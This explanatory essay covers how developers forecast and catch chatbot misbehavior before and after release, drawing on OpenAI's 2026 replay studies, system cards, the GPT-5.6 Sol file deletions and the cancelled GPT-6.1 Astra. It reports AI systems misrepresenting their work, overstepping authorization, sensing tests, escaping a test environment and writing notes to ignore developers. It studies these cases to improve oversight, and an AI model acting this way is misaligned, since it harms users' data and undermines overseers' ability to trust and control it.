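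OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists the behavior as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which suggests a second incentive, since the model is supposed to cite sources after a real search but has none to cite after a calculation. Either way, the user may get the right answer but trust it for the wrong reason.

Williams and colleagues tested whether replaying conversations would have revealed a problem in GPT-5.1 by having the model respond to conversations from before its release. Their automated audit identified calculator hacking, so OpenAI could have found it before the public did. They call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common fault, and the audit might miss a rarer or subtler one.

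Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, but the messages users had already sent to GPT-5 were enough to bring it out. Testers could easily have asked such ordinary questions themselves. To notice the fault, they would also have needed to compare the record of what the model did in its browser with its reply to the user, which few people would do without a reason to be suspicious.

The increase in goblin mentions also began with GPT-5.1, and its replayed answers probably contained some of these mentions. But in its audit, OpenAI looked only for new kinds of misaligned behavior, such as deception, which wouldn't include an odd metaphor.

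### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues studied the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They used about 200,000 conversations from each of the first three models and about 700,000 from GPT-5.4. All came from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT doesn't save to the user's history. If people use Temporary Chats for sensitive subjects, the sample contains too few conversations about those subjects.

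The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior and used GPT-5 Thinking as the grader. Eleven were forms of disallowed content, such as harassment, sexual content and encouragement of delusions. The other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to be working in the background.

The researchers first tested whether replaying conversations could predict if a fault would become more or less common with the next model. They compared this method with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. Those prompts cover nine kinds of disallowed content, so three changes of model gave 27 comparisons. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases (92 percent), and the challenging prompts in 7 (54 percent).

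The difference is large, but it rests on a small number of cases, and ties explain part of it. Three of the six misses for the challenging prompts were ties on extremism, where neither the old nor the new model gave an unsafe answer to any of the prompts, so the test made no prediction. It was right in seven of the ten cases where it did make one. When the researchers included the smaller changes, the replays were right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

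Predicting the actual rate is harder. According to OpenAI, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate was 10 per 100,000, the forecast might have been 15 or about 7. Across all 60 forecasts, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some of these faults are more than a hundred times as common as others, so a forecaster could get a high correlation just by knowing which ones are common.

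The table gives some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Kind of misbehavior | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
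| Presenting facts the model's reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first forecast is excellent, since it predicted a threefold increase that nobody could have foreseen from GPT-5.2's record. But OpenAI would also have expected calculator hacking to fall by 85 percent. Instead, it more than tripled, reaching 21 times the forecast rate.

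The main test compared the replays' forecasts with the assumption that each fault would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. The replays did better for 11 of the 20 faults, but their average score was slightly worse. Under the scoring rule, which penalized a forecast according to how unlikely it made the real result, the poor forecasts for calculator hacking and invented facts outweighed the good one for tool results.

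Assuming no change is a strong baseline because most faults don't change much from one model to the next, but it can never warn of an increase. The replays were more accurate than this baseline for eight of the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine whose rates changed less. Developers mainly need to know about the large changes, so the replays are more useful than their average score suggests. But nobody knows before a release which faults will change, and a false alarm about a stable one can waste time.

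To guard against bias, the researchers publicly registered their forecasts and statistical tests in March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. In April, after the release, they improved the method and registered new forecasts a day before looking at the real rates. The GPT-5.4 forecasts were therefore blind, but those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. After seeing the results, they found two mistakes in the forecasts they were using for comparison. Correcting these mistakes made the replays look worse, and the researchers published the corrected figures.

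### Copying the product as well as the conversation

A forecast can be wrong because people's messages have changed since the developer collected them, or because the test setup differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated the two causes by having GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own period of public use. Those messages were not out of date, so any remaining difference from the real rates had to come mainly from the setup.

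The test setup caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. The researchers estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of only about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was running the model through different software from the public version, a mismatch they have since corrected. Calculator hacking was especially sensitive to this, probably because it depends on how the model's browser works. Grok's failure in July 2025 was an extreme example of the same problem, since only the public version contained the harmful instructions.

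Copying the setup is harder when a model uses tools. A coding assistant may read files, run programs and send requests over a network, sometimes hundreds of times in one task. The files and websites may have changed since the original task. If the developer lets an untested model use live systems, the model may cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict.

OpenAI therefore uses a second model to simulate the tools. When the model under test tries to open a file or run a command, the second model generates a plausible response. The researchers gave this second model the record of the original task, a copy of the code from that time, a collection of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

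The researchers tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff. They showed another model the real ending of a task and a simulated one, and asked which was real. The simulation fooled the model only 11.6 percent of the time without the extra help and 49.5 percent of the time with all of it, which is about what guessing would give. A stronger model or an experienced programmer might notice differences that this model missed.

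### Whether the model recognizes a replay

A realistic conversation also gives a model fewer clues that it is being tested. The survey *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists more realistic tests among the remedies for models that behave differently when tested. To measure how much this helped, Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use.

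GPT-5.2 labeled between 98.9 and 100 percent of the records from traditional tests as tests, depending on the kind of test. It also labeled 5.38 percent of real conversations and about 5.1 percent of replayed ones as tests. Its reasoning suggested that it recognized traditional tests by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mislabeled often involved homework or people trying out what ChatGPT could do.

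These figures show what the model can recognize when asked. The researchers also searched its reasoning to see whether it thinks about being tested while it works. In alignment tests, GPT-5.2 explicitly mentioned that it was being evaluated in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of cases, compared with 0.018 percent in real use. It also reasoned about how someone might grade or monitor it in at least 62 percent of those tests, compared with 0.12 percent of real conversations. On every measure, the rate in the replays was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use.

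This is good evidence that a replayed chat looks ordinary to the model, but replaying doesn't remove every difference between testing and use. In an online discussion of Williams and colleagues' work, one commenter noted that models tend to mention being tested when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly. Since this seems to happen in real use too, a model may sometimes behave as if it were in a test when real people depend on the result.

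### Public conversations for outside testers

Outside researchers lack the recent private conversations this method relies on, because only the developer has access to them. Williams and colleagues therefore tried using public conversations from WildChat. WildChat's contributors received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to have their conversations published without their names.

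The researchers had three of the GPT-5-series models answer 100,000 WildChat conversations each and compared the results with real ChatGPT use. The WildChat forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. In 63.9 percent of cases, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less often, compared with 50 percent for guessing. That accuracy is modest, but respectable for conversations that were two or three years old.

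*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports a wider set of comparisons that included five OpenAI models. About 95 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. If the forecast for a fault is 10 per 100,000, the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 110 per 100,000. An outsider could use such a forecast to tell a common fault from a very rare one, but not to detect a moderate increase.

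Replaying WildChat conversations produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in public use. An outside group that tried this before the model's release might have found the fault, but it would have needed access to the unreleased model and a record of the model's browser use. Forecasts were much less accurate for faults involving tools and long tasks in general than for other faults. Few people in 2023 asked chatbots to do that kind of work.

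WildChat's conversations are also short. In the sample that Sheahan and Carroll used, about 67 percent had at most two user messages, and 3 percent consisted of a single greeting. WildChat would be a poor choice for finding faults like Bing Chat's, which often appeared after a long exchange.

Outsiders are also limited because developers don't usually publish a model's full reasoning, which can show that the model had identified a statement as false. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for deception and similar faults rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, an increase that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found a larger effect for concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled.

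Anyone can use public conversations to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to label each answer as misaligned or not. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditor, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order.

This agreement is surprising, because Petri creates elaborate scenarios to draw out serious misbehavior, while most people in WildChat were asking ordinary questions. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary conversations may give some indication of how a model will behave when the stakes are high. But they also consider that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect common problems, such as false statements and poor judgment about when to refuse, rather than serious misbehavior. They don't settle which explanation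 is right. They acknowledge that an OpenAI model may rate other OpenAI models too favorably. A second judge produced almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

### Replays in OpenAI's releases

OpenAI first included such forecasts in a system card in March 2026, as a pilot for GPT-5.4. The card implied that about 47 of every 100,000 replies would violate the company's harassment policy. Williams and colleagues later measured about 63. OpenAI used the pilot mainly to check for a serious deterioration and found none.

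The following month, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) called the method "still experimental" and said its estimates were sometimes significantly biased. OpenAI also replayed its employees' coding tasks for the first time. GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often than GPT-5.4, for example by treating existing work as its own or changing code when the user had only asked a question. Nearly all of these faults were minor.

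By July, OpenAI had more confidence in the method. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compared replays of GPT-5.5 with replays of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models, so that any error affecting both would partly cancel out. OpenAI forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40 percent, from 0.05 to 0.07 percent of replies, but judged the model still safe enough to release. It also forecast that harmful answers about mental health would fall by roughly 40 percent. However, its statistical test was lenient enough that about one in ten categories with no real change would appear to have changed by chance.

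The audit found no new kind of misaligned behavior in GPT-5.6 Sol's chat replies, and no calculator hacking. The calculator hacking result deserves some caution after the 21-fold underestimate for GPT-5.4. OpenAI had improved its setup by then, and replays of GPT-5.5 came within a factor of 1.5 of the real rates for a typical kind of misaligned behavior. But some of the remaining errors were too large to be due to chance.

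OpenAI could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against real use because it had changed the method too much in the meantime. Being able to make this check is one of the method's main advantages. A developer could avoid the problem by keeping the old version of its software and running it again after the release.

For coding, the replays forecast worse behavior from GPT-5.6 Sol. It took seriously unwanted actions, including deleting things without permission, more often than GPT-5.5 did in the replayed tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that many of OpenAI's observations about the model's overreach came from these replays. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored real use by its own staff, so the forecast was at least roughly right.

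OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports better results for the next major model. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol complete the same 54,218 coding tasks from its staff. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior, and Sol received 73. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but there are two reasons to interpret it cautiously.

Astra showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6 percent of the tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol and 0.76 percent in the original work. The last figure is not directly comparable because the original tasks involved several models. When OpenAI counted only tasks in which neither model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol, so stated suspicion is unlikely to explain the improvement. The simulated work was also easier to recognize as simulated than in the earlier study. The judge mistook the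 simulated version for the real one 42.6 percent of the time, somewhat less often than it would have by guessing.

The other reason is that the monitor relied partly on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely to reveal misbehavior. Some of the drop in flags could therefore be due to the monitor missing more misbehavior. OpenAI's other tests also found Astra better behaved than Sol, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Any method that uses a model's reasoning as evidence will have this problem if later models' reasoning reveals less.

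### Updates, first products and new features

Replaying conversations works best when next month's users will behave much like last month's, as is usually the case when a popular chatbot is updated. Before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI could have had the new version answer a large sample of March's messages, which surely included business ideas and decisions about medication. A grader could then have compared each answer with the old model's and counted how often the new version added undeserved praise.

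Even with replayed conversations, someone would have had to ask the grader to check for flattery. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 faults, but flattery in general was not one of them. The closest were encouraging delusions and encouraging emotional dependence, and their forecast for the second was only a third of the real rate.

Microsoft had far fewer real conversations to replay before it launched Bing Chat, because nobody outside the company had used that product. It could have replayed conversations from its earlier trials of Sydney in India and other markets. These would have been more realistic than invented ones, and Gupta's complaint shows that at least one was highly relevant. But the people in those trials had not read about the chatbot's secret name or its leaked instructions, and they were using a less capable product, so they had less reason to talk to it at length.

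Replays can also miss faults like Bing Chat's, which grew as the model continued in the tone of its own earlier replies. In a replay, the old model wrote the earlier replies. Suppose the new model behaves like the invented chatbot whose hostility climbs from 1 percent to about 9 percent of replies as conversations get longer. If the old model was always friendly, the replays will show only the 1 percent, however long the conversations are. The preliminary experiments with several turns suggest this mattered little for the GPT-5 series, but a developer can't assume the same for a new kind of model. It could check by letting the new model write every reply in a few hundred long conversations, with a simulated user taking over where the old messages no longer fit.

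Replays also miss very rare faults. OpenAI says the method could not measure anything that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying a larger share of the conversations likely to cause trouble, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. In the meantime, they recommend red teams and other targeted tests for rare and severe harms.

A larger sample doesn't help with uses that a new feature makes possible. If a company lets its chatbot send email, last month's conversations will contain few requests to send any, and none in which the chatbot could have sent a message to the wrong person. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show how well the method would work after such a sudden change in what a model can do. People also change their habits when a model improves, as they did when they began asking ChatGPT for personal advice.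 Testers can use the most recent conversations to help with these gradual changes, but to test a new feature, they have to invent uses for it themselves or let a small group of people try it.

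## Limited releases, monitoring and the decision to launch

In a limited release, a developer gives a small group access to a new feature, then widens access as it finds and fixes problems. Companies defend the practice by arguing that some failures appear only in public. Critics object that it makes customers into testers without asking them. Someone still has to decide whether any fault found during a limited release is bad enough to stop the launch.

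### The argument for learning in public

In his 2016 apology for Tay, Peter Lee wrote that getting AI right means improving it step by step with many people, often in public. Seven years later, Microsoft's executives defended the Bing preview similarly, saying that a laboratory could reveal only so much. Both statements followed an embarrassment and were partly excuses, but the argument has some force. No company can hire testers with the habits and moods of millions of people, and some conditions, such as news coverage of a chatbot's own mistakes, don't exist until the chatbot is public. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, a post on OpenAI's research blog, Sheahan (2026) argues that some failures inevitably appear only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use.

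OpenAI calls its version of this approach iterative deployment. When it released the GPT-5.6 models in July 2026, OpenAI said it was starting conservatively and would adjust the safeguards as it learned from real use. The cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model, blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. They also interfered with some harmless work, so the company let users retry a blocked request on a less capable model. This kind of gradual release restricts what the product will do for all users.

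A "gradual" release can mean holding a model back until the company has evidence that it is safe, or releasing it and correcting it as complaints arrive. In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages and held back the larger versions at first. When the company later cited that release to explain its approach, Miles Brundage, who had worked on policy at OpenAI, accused it of revising its own history, according to Wccftech's *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company*. OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that the best time to act is before risks "fully materialize", which is compatible with either policy.

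Companies sometimes rely on measures they can take after release because a test beforehand is hard to design. In April 2025, OpenAI decided to deal with malicious persuasion mainly through its terms of service. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. A safety researcher at another organization thought the decision was reasonable, partly because manipulation is difficult to evaluate before release. Manipulation may work slowly and on one particular person, which makes it hard to test for but also hard to detect after release, and terms of service do little good if nobody notices violations.

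### The objection

Most people who use a new chatbot haven't agreed to take part in a test. Those who joined Bing's waiting list at least knew they were getting a preview. The person who told GPT-4o about stopping their medication was just using ChatGPT, as were the people in OpenAI's A/B test. If the model gives such users bad advice, the company learns from a mistake that harms them.

Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, compared AI agents to cars in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* (September 2026). He said nobody would ask whether a carmaker should release a vehicle knowing that its brakes sometimes fail. The comparison works well for faults the developer knows about. When the fault is unknown, the developer is more like a carmaker that has never tested the brakes in the rain, and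 the important question is how hard that test would have been to run.

Before launch, testers could easily have typed "repeat after me" to Tay, spent an evening in personal conversation with Bing Chat, or given GPT-4o a list of bad business ideas. If a company can always say afterwards that nobody could have foreseen the problem, it has less reason to run such tests.

The two sides agree more than this suggests. Microsoft and OpenAI both tested their products before release and never proposed skipping that step. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford, who told the Science Media Centre that launch decisions need independent oversight, also said that testing can't reveal everything a model might do in a new situation. Some faults will therefore reach the public under any policy. The two sides disagree about which faults a company may leave for the public to find. The answer depends on how much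 harm a fault does, whether anyone can undo the harm, and how quickly somebody notices.

| Fault | Harm to the person affected | Can anyone undo it? | How soon would users notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1's goblins | Almost none | There is little to undo | After many conversations |
| Bing Chat's insults and threats | Distress | Partly, with an apology | At once |
| GPT-4o's praise for stopping medication | Possibly serious illness | Not always | Perhaps never |
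| A coding agent's deletion of files | Loss of work or business records | Only with a backup | Often at once |

The argument for discovering problems after release is strong for the goblins, a harmless habit that nobody could have predicted. It is weak for the advice about medication, because testers could have asked for it before release, and the person who received it might have been pleased with it and not reported it. Bing Chat's insults fall somewhere in between, since the people they upset knew immediately that something was wrong and could tell Microsoft.

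### What makes a limited release informative

Bing's waiting list was a limited release, though a very large one. It helped Microsoft learn within about a week that long sessions could go wrong, but it was less effective at containing the damage. Microsoft capped conversation length only the day after The New York Times published Roose's transcript, and the timing suggests that bad publicity forced the decision. The earlier trial in India was also a limited release, but Gupta's complaint could help only if it reached the people preparing the launch.

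Releasing a chatbot to fewer users limits the harm from a fault but delays its discovery. Suppose that a fault occurs in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, that one affected user in ten complains, and that the company acts after 20 complaints. By then, about 200 people will have encountered the fault. With 10 million conversations a day, this takes about five hours. If the rollback takes another day, as it did with GPT-4o, the fault will affect a further 1,000 people. If the company instead releases the product to 1 percent of its users, the fault takes 20 days to affect 200 people, and only 10 more encounter it during the rollback. The limited release reduces the number of people affected from about 1,200 to 210, but the company takes almost three weeks longer to act.

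Better monitoring shortens the wait. If a program catches half of the failures, the company will have its 20 reports after 40 failures, which takes four days in the limited release. So the records a company keeps matter as much as the number of people it admits. It needs whole conversations, because a single reply won't show drift, and it needs a record of what the model did as well as what it wrote. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking would have looked like an ordinary search without a record of the model's actions. Many users don't want a company to read their conversations, but a developer can ask volunteers in a limited release to accept closer monitoring as a condition of early access.

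The choice of participants also affects what a limited release can reveal. GPT-5.6 began on June 26, 2026, with a preview for a small group of trusted partners. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the US government requested this and knew who was taking part. Trusted partners are a sensible choice when the main worry is that criminals will misuse a model. But they are probably more careful than the average customer, and more likely to have backups and staff who check the results. They could use an agent for weeks without discovering what happens when a careless user gives it full control of a computer.

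A developer can also release a model to its own employees first. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that limited, monitored internal use of a model built for very long tasks had exposed unwanted behavior that its tests had missed, so it paused access and wrote new tests. Internal use can also do harm, especially if the model can reach outside websites. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI therefore required an alignment evaluation that could block even internal use, and it monitored full records of the model's work, including its written reasoning.

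Finally, the developer should decide before a limited release what results would make it withdraw the new version. Otherwise, people who want to launch will set the standard after seeing the results, with a launch date approaching. Suppose the old version of a chatbot draws 2 serious complaints in every 10,000 conversations. If the new version is no worse, a limited release of 50,000 conversations should draw about 10, and the developer might promise to withdraw it if there are 20 or more. The developer would then withdraw a version with the old complaint rate less than 1 percent of the time, and a version with three times that rate about 98 percent of the time. A rule based on complaints would not have caught GPT-4o's flattery, though, because people seldom complain about being praised.

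### AI judges that read real conversations

Few users file a complaint, but many show in other ways that a conversation is going badly. Sheahan used these signs to search for faults in ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data. AI judges first looked for conversations in which the user's mood got worse. They then checked whether ChatGPT had done anything wrong that might explain the change, and quoted the evidence. Finally, they grouped the faults into common themes.

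Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's Model Spec. In one conversation, a user who had just felt an earthquake asked where its center was. ChatGPT described a different earthquake and, when the user questioned this, insisted there was no evidence of a recent one nearby. In another, ChatGPT promised to work on a task in the background, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours. A third user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, without making clear whether to clear a few cells or remove whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that removed the rows, and the user lost all their data.

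In the spreadsheet case, the code did one of the things the user might have meant, so a grader reading only the answer might have approved it. The mistake became obvious only when the user ran the code and came back annoyed. A replay would not include that reaction because it stops at the model's reply.

Worsening mood helps in choosing which conversations to read, but it is a poor way to count faults. Suppose it occurs in 1,000 of 10,000 conversations, and that 4 percent of these contain a violation, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Judges who read only the 1,000 will find 40 violations and miss 180 in the other conversations. A company with enough computing power can also have the judges read a random sample, which would show how common each fault is.

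The method has a more serious weakness with flattery. A user may leave happy after GPT-4o praises a terrible plan, so the conversation would never reach the judges. The same problem affected the A/B test that led OpenAI to release the flattering version. Sheahan reports that the judges found some faults users apparently hadn't noticed, but these were in conversations where something had already upset the user. It was mostly luck that the judges picked out a conversation in which a user asked ChatGPT to polish a message begging someone for a gift card, which looked like a romance scam. They had mistaken the distress in the message for the user's own.

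Sheahan checked the judges in two ways. The judges reproduced known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 using only the text of conversations, such as the complaint that GPT-5 was less warm. This shows that they can detect large differences, but not that they would find an unfamiliar one. OpenAI also compared the judges' severity scores, from 0 to 7, with human experts' ratings of how serious each fault was. GPT-5's scores were closer to the experts' than those of two older OpenAI models, o3 and o1, and it was better at finding real faults without false alarms. OpenAI could hardly have run a good version of this system when Bing Chat appeared.

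Faults that users report can also become tests for the next model. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. Sol repeated the flagged errors significantly less often than GPT-5.5 did, but it made only slightly fewer errors overall. Barez warned that a model can improve on the tests that revealed a problem while the underlying problem remains.

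### GPT-5.6 Sol and the deleted files

After finding a fault, a company still has to decide what to do about it, as two OpenAI models from the summer of 2026 illustrate. Both can work as agents, which edit files, run programs and use online services to carry out tasks. An agent's mistakes can therefore destroy something before anyone reads its output.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on July 9, 2026, with a system card that described a tendency to go beyond what users wanted. In one case from OpenAI's internal use, an employee authorized Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers on a shared server). Sol couldn't find machines with those names, so it picked three others without asking, shut down the programs running on them and deleted working folders. When the employee objected, it stopped and acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine might have been lost. In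 another case, Sol copied stored login credentials to a different machine without authorization to keep a job running. It also edited a research draft to say it had verified an equation when it knew it hadn't.

OpenAI's standard test had given a more reassuring result. The test places a user's changes and data in the agent's way and checks whether the agent can finish a difficult task without overwriting them. Although Sol avoided overwriting them slightly less often than GPT-5.5 did, the two models did equally well on a combined measure that also required finishing the task. Sol did this without the cautious instructions OpenAI had previously added to help its models. But the replays of employees' coding tasks and the monitoring of Sol's work inside the company had both exposed the fault.

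The test checks whether an agent preserves data that is in its way, which differs from what happened with the virtual machines. In that incident, an employee had asked for a deletion, and Sol chose a substitute when the target was missing. OpenAI suspects that Sol's persistence contributed to the incident, particularly at the highest reasoning settings, which its staff use widely. System prompts that urged the model to keep going could make the problem worse. Customers also write such prompts, because an agent that gives up easily isn't much use.

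OpenAI released Sol anyway. It judged that such behavior was still rare, and it advised users to supervise the agent's work, especially on long tasks. It also argued that broad access would improve safety because the models were better at finding and fixing security flaws than at exploiting them. The system card shows that the company had detected the fault, so releasing Sol was a decision to accept the risk.

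Within days, users reported that Sol had deleted their files. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss*, a July 12 entry in an international database of AI incidents, refers to multiple developers who lost files or whole databases. AI software wrote the entry from press coverage, so it adds little independent evidence. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes one user who acknowledged running the agent in full-access mode, which let it work directly on his computer. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later contacted him and offered help.

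These reports don't show how often Sol deleted things it shouldn't have. In OpenAI's later comparison with GPT-6 Astra, Sol received about one flag for serious misbehavior of any kind per 740 replayed tasks. At that rate, a programmer who gave Sol ten such tasks a day would see one serious problem every two or three months, and customers who together gave it 100,000 a day would see about 135 a day. These figures are only a rough guide, because OpenAI's staff use the model differently from most customers and a flag isn't proof of harm.

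The user in full-access mode may have contributed to his own loss, since he had removed a barrier that might have saved his files. But few customers read system cards, and the advice to supervise Sol fits poorly with its main attraction, its ability to work alone for hours. OpenAI could also have made the agent pause before any deletion the user had not specified exactly. This would often have annoyed users when the deletion was fine, and the company would have had to weigh that annoyance against the risk of losing a database.

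There was also no quick rollback like the one for GPT-4o. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August 6 update, states that people using Sol through the Codex coding tool or ChatGPT Work still had the July version. OpenAI may have changed the surrounding software in the meantime. Going back to an older model would have prevented further deletions but would not have restored anyone's files.

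One remedy is to monitor agents while they work, a service OpenAI offers to companies that build products on its models. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a monitor that reviews the agent's reasoning and actions in situations with serious consequences, such as deleting data or sending sensitive information, and can stop the conversation. However, the agent doesn't wait for the monitor to review each step, so it may finish a deletion before the monitor stops it. OpenAI warns that the monitor can miss problems or flag legitimate work, and still recommends that a person approve consequential actions.

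### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, eleven weeks after releasing Sol, OpenAI announced that it would not release another agent, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and Codex in October. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

Most of the detail comes from The Wall Street Journal, which interviewed Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, quotes the newspaper as reporting that the model was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. According to Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model did worse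 than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within what the user had authorized and the other on reporting its actions accurately.

The same model had improved by becoming less "lazy", or less inclined to abandon a difficult task. Jain told the Journal that there was a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness when a task "hits friction". Sol's persistence had caused trouble for much the same reason. If training rewards an agent for finishing, the agent may learn to get past every obstacle, including those meant to protect people.

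Sol and GPT-6.1 Astra had similar faults, and OpenAI knew about them before each planned launch. The company may have become more cautious over the summer. In July, it disclosed that models it was evaluating had broken out of their test environment and into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. After that, an agent that oversteps its permission must have looked more dangerous.

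But the two decisions also had different baselines. GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, was better than Sol at staying within authorized scope, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra, but that doesn't show whether it was better or worse than Sol, so OpenAI may have canceled a model that behaved better than one it had already released. Baronchelli noted that the information released so far did not show how likely the canceled model was to cause harm.

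The consequences of holding back a release were different too. Sol was the flagship of a new family, while GPT-6.1 Astra was an update to a model that was less than a month old and already available. Canceling Astra meant customers kept a good product for a while longer. They did not wait long for the next one, because OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which has a section on "Blocker Deception", on November 17.

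Outside experts mostly welcomed the cancellation. Barez called it great news, but he wanted a way to find out how OpenAI had reached the decision, and he didn't think such choices should depend on a company's voluntary process. His point also applies to Sol, because in both cases OpenAI designed the tests, set the standard, read the results and decided what to do. Customers had to trust that OpenAI would not lower the standard when a more valuable product failed to meet it.

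### OpenAI's promise to disclose misbehavior

Less than two weeks before it canceled the model, OpenAI had set out rules for disclosing such problems after outside researchers exposed one it had kept private. The researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a nearly abandoned website for German software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Its operators had not joined a waiting list or signed up for anything. OpenAI acknowledged on September 5 that it had not disclosed the episode. In a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*, it said it was "past time" to define when and how it would share such incidents.

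The company published OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on September 16, together with six reports of misbehavior. It covers cases in which models acted without authorization, coordinated with other models or evaded oversight, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, set out the procedure. Any employee may flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks:

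- If the case is ready for disclosure, OpenAI will report it publicly within six business days.
- If it needs a minor investigation, OpenAI will report it within 12 business days.
- If it needs a larger investigation, which will usually mean a complicated case involving other organizations, OpenAI will take longer. It may publish an initial notice in the meantime.

Security concerns, legal duties and the need to warn affected parties first can delay the release of details about an incident. If colleagues overrule an employee who thinks OpenAI should disclose an incident, the employee can take the matter to senior leadership. OpenAI says it will lean toward disclosure even when it isn't sure an incident is significant. It also wants to work with other developers, researchers and regulators on more objective criteria for disclosure.

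The six reports suggest why deadlines are useful. In one, a model searched public code for leaked passwords to online services, tried to use disposable email accounts, and made up earnings figures when it could not find the real ones. In another, an unreleased Astra model wrote notes for its own later use that included directions to ignore its developers' messages. OpenAI found 27 such notes. Models also uploaded users' material to public file-hosting sites without asking. OpenAI said it had observed all six behaviors in the last six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October. If both are right, OpenAI took months to notice at least one incident, and a reporting deadline can't help with an incident the company hasn't discovered.

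Many security experts thought that basic precautions would have prevented a good number of these incidents. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, partly agreed. He told Fried and Sabin that the models had improved faster than OpenAI expected, but that the company could also have done some things better internally.

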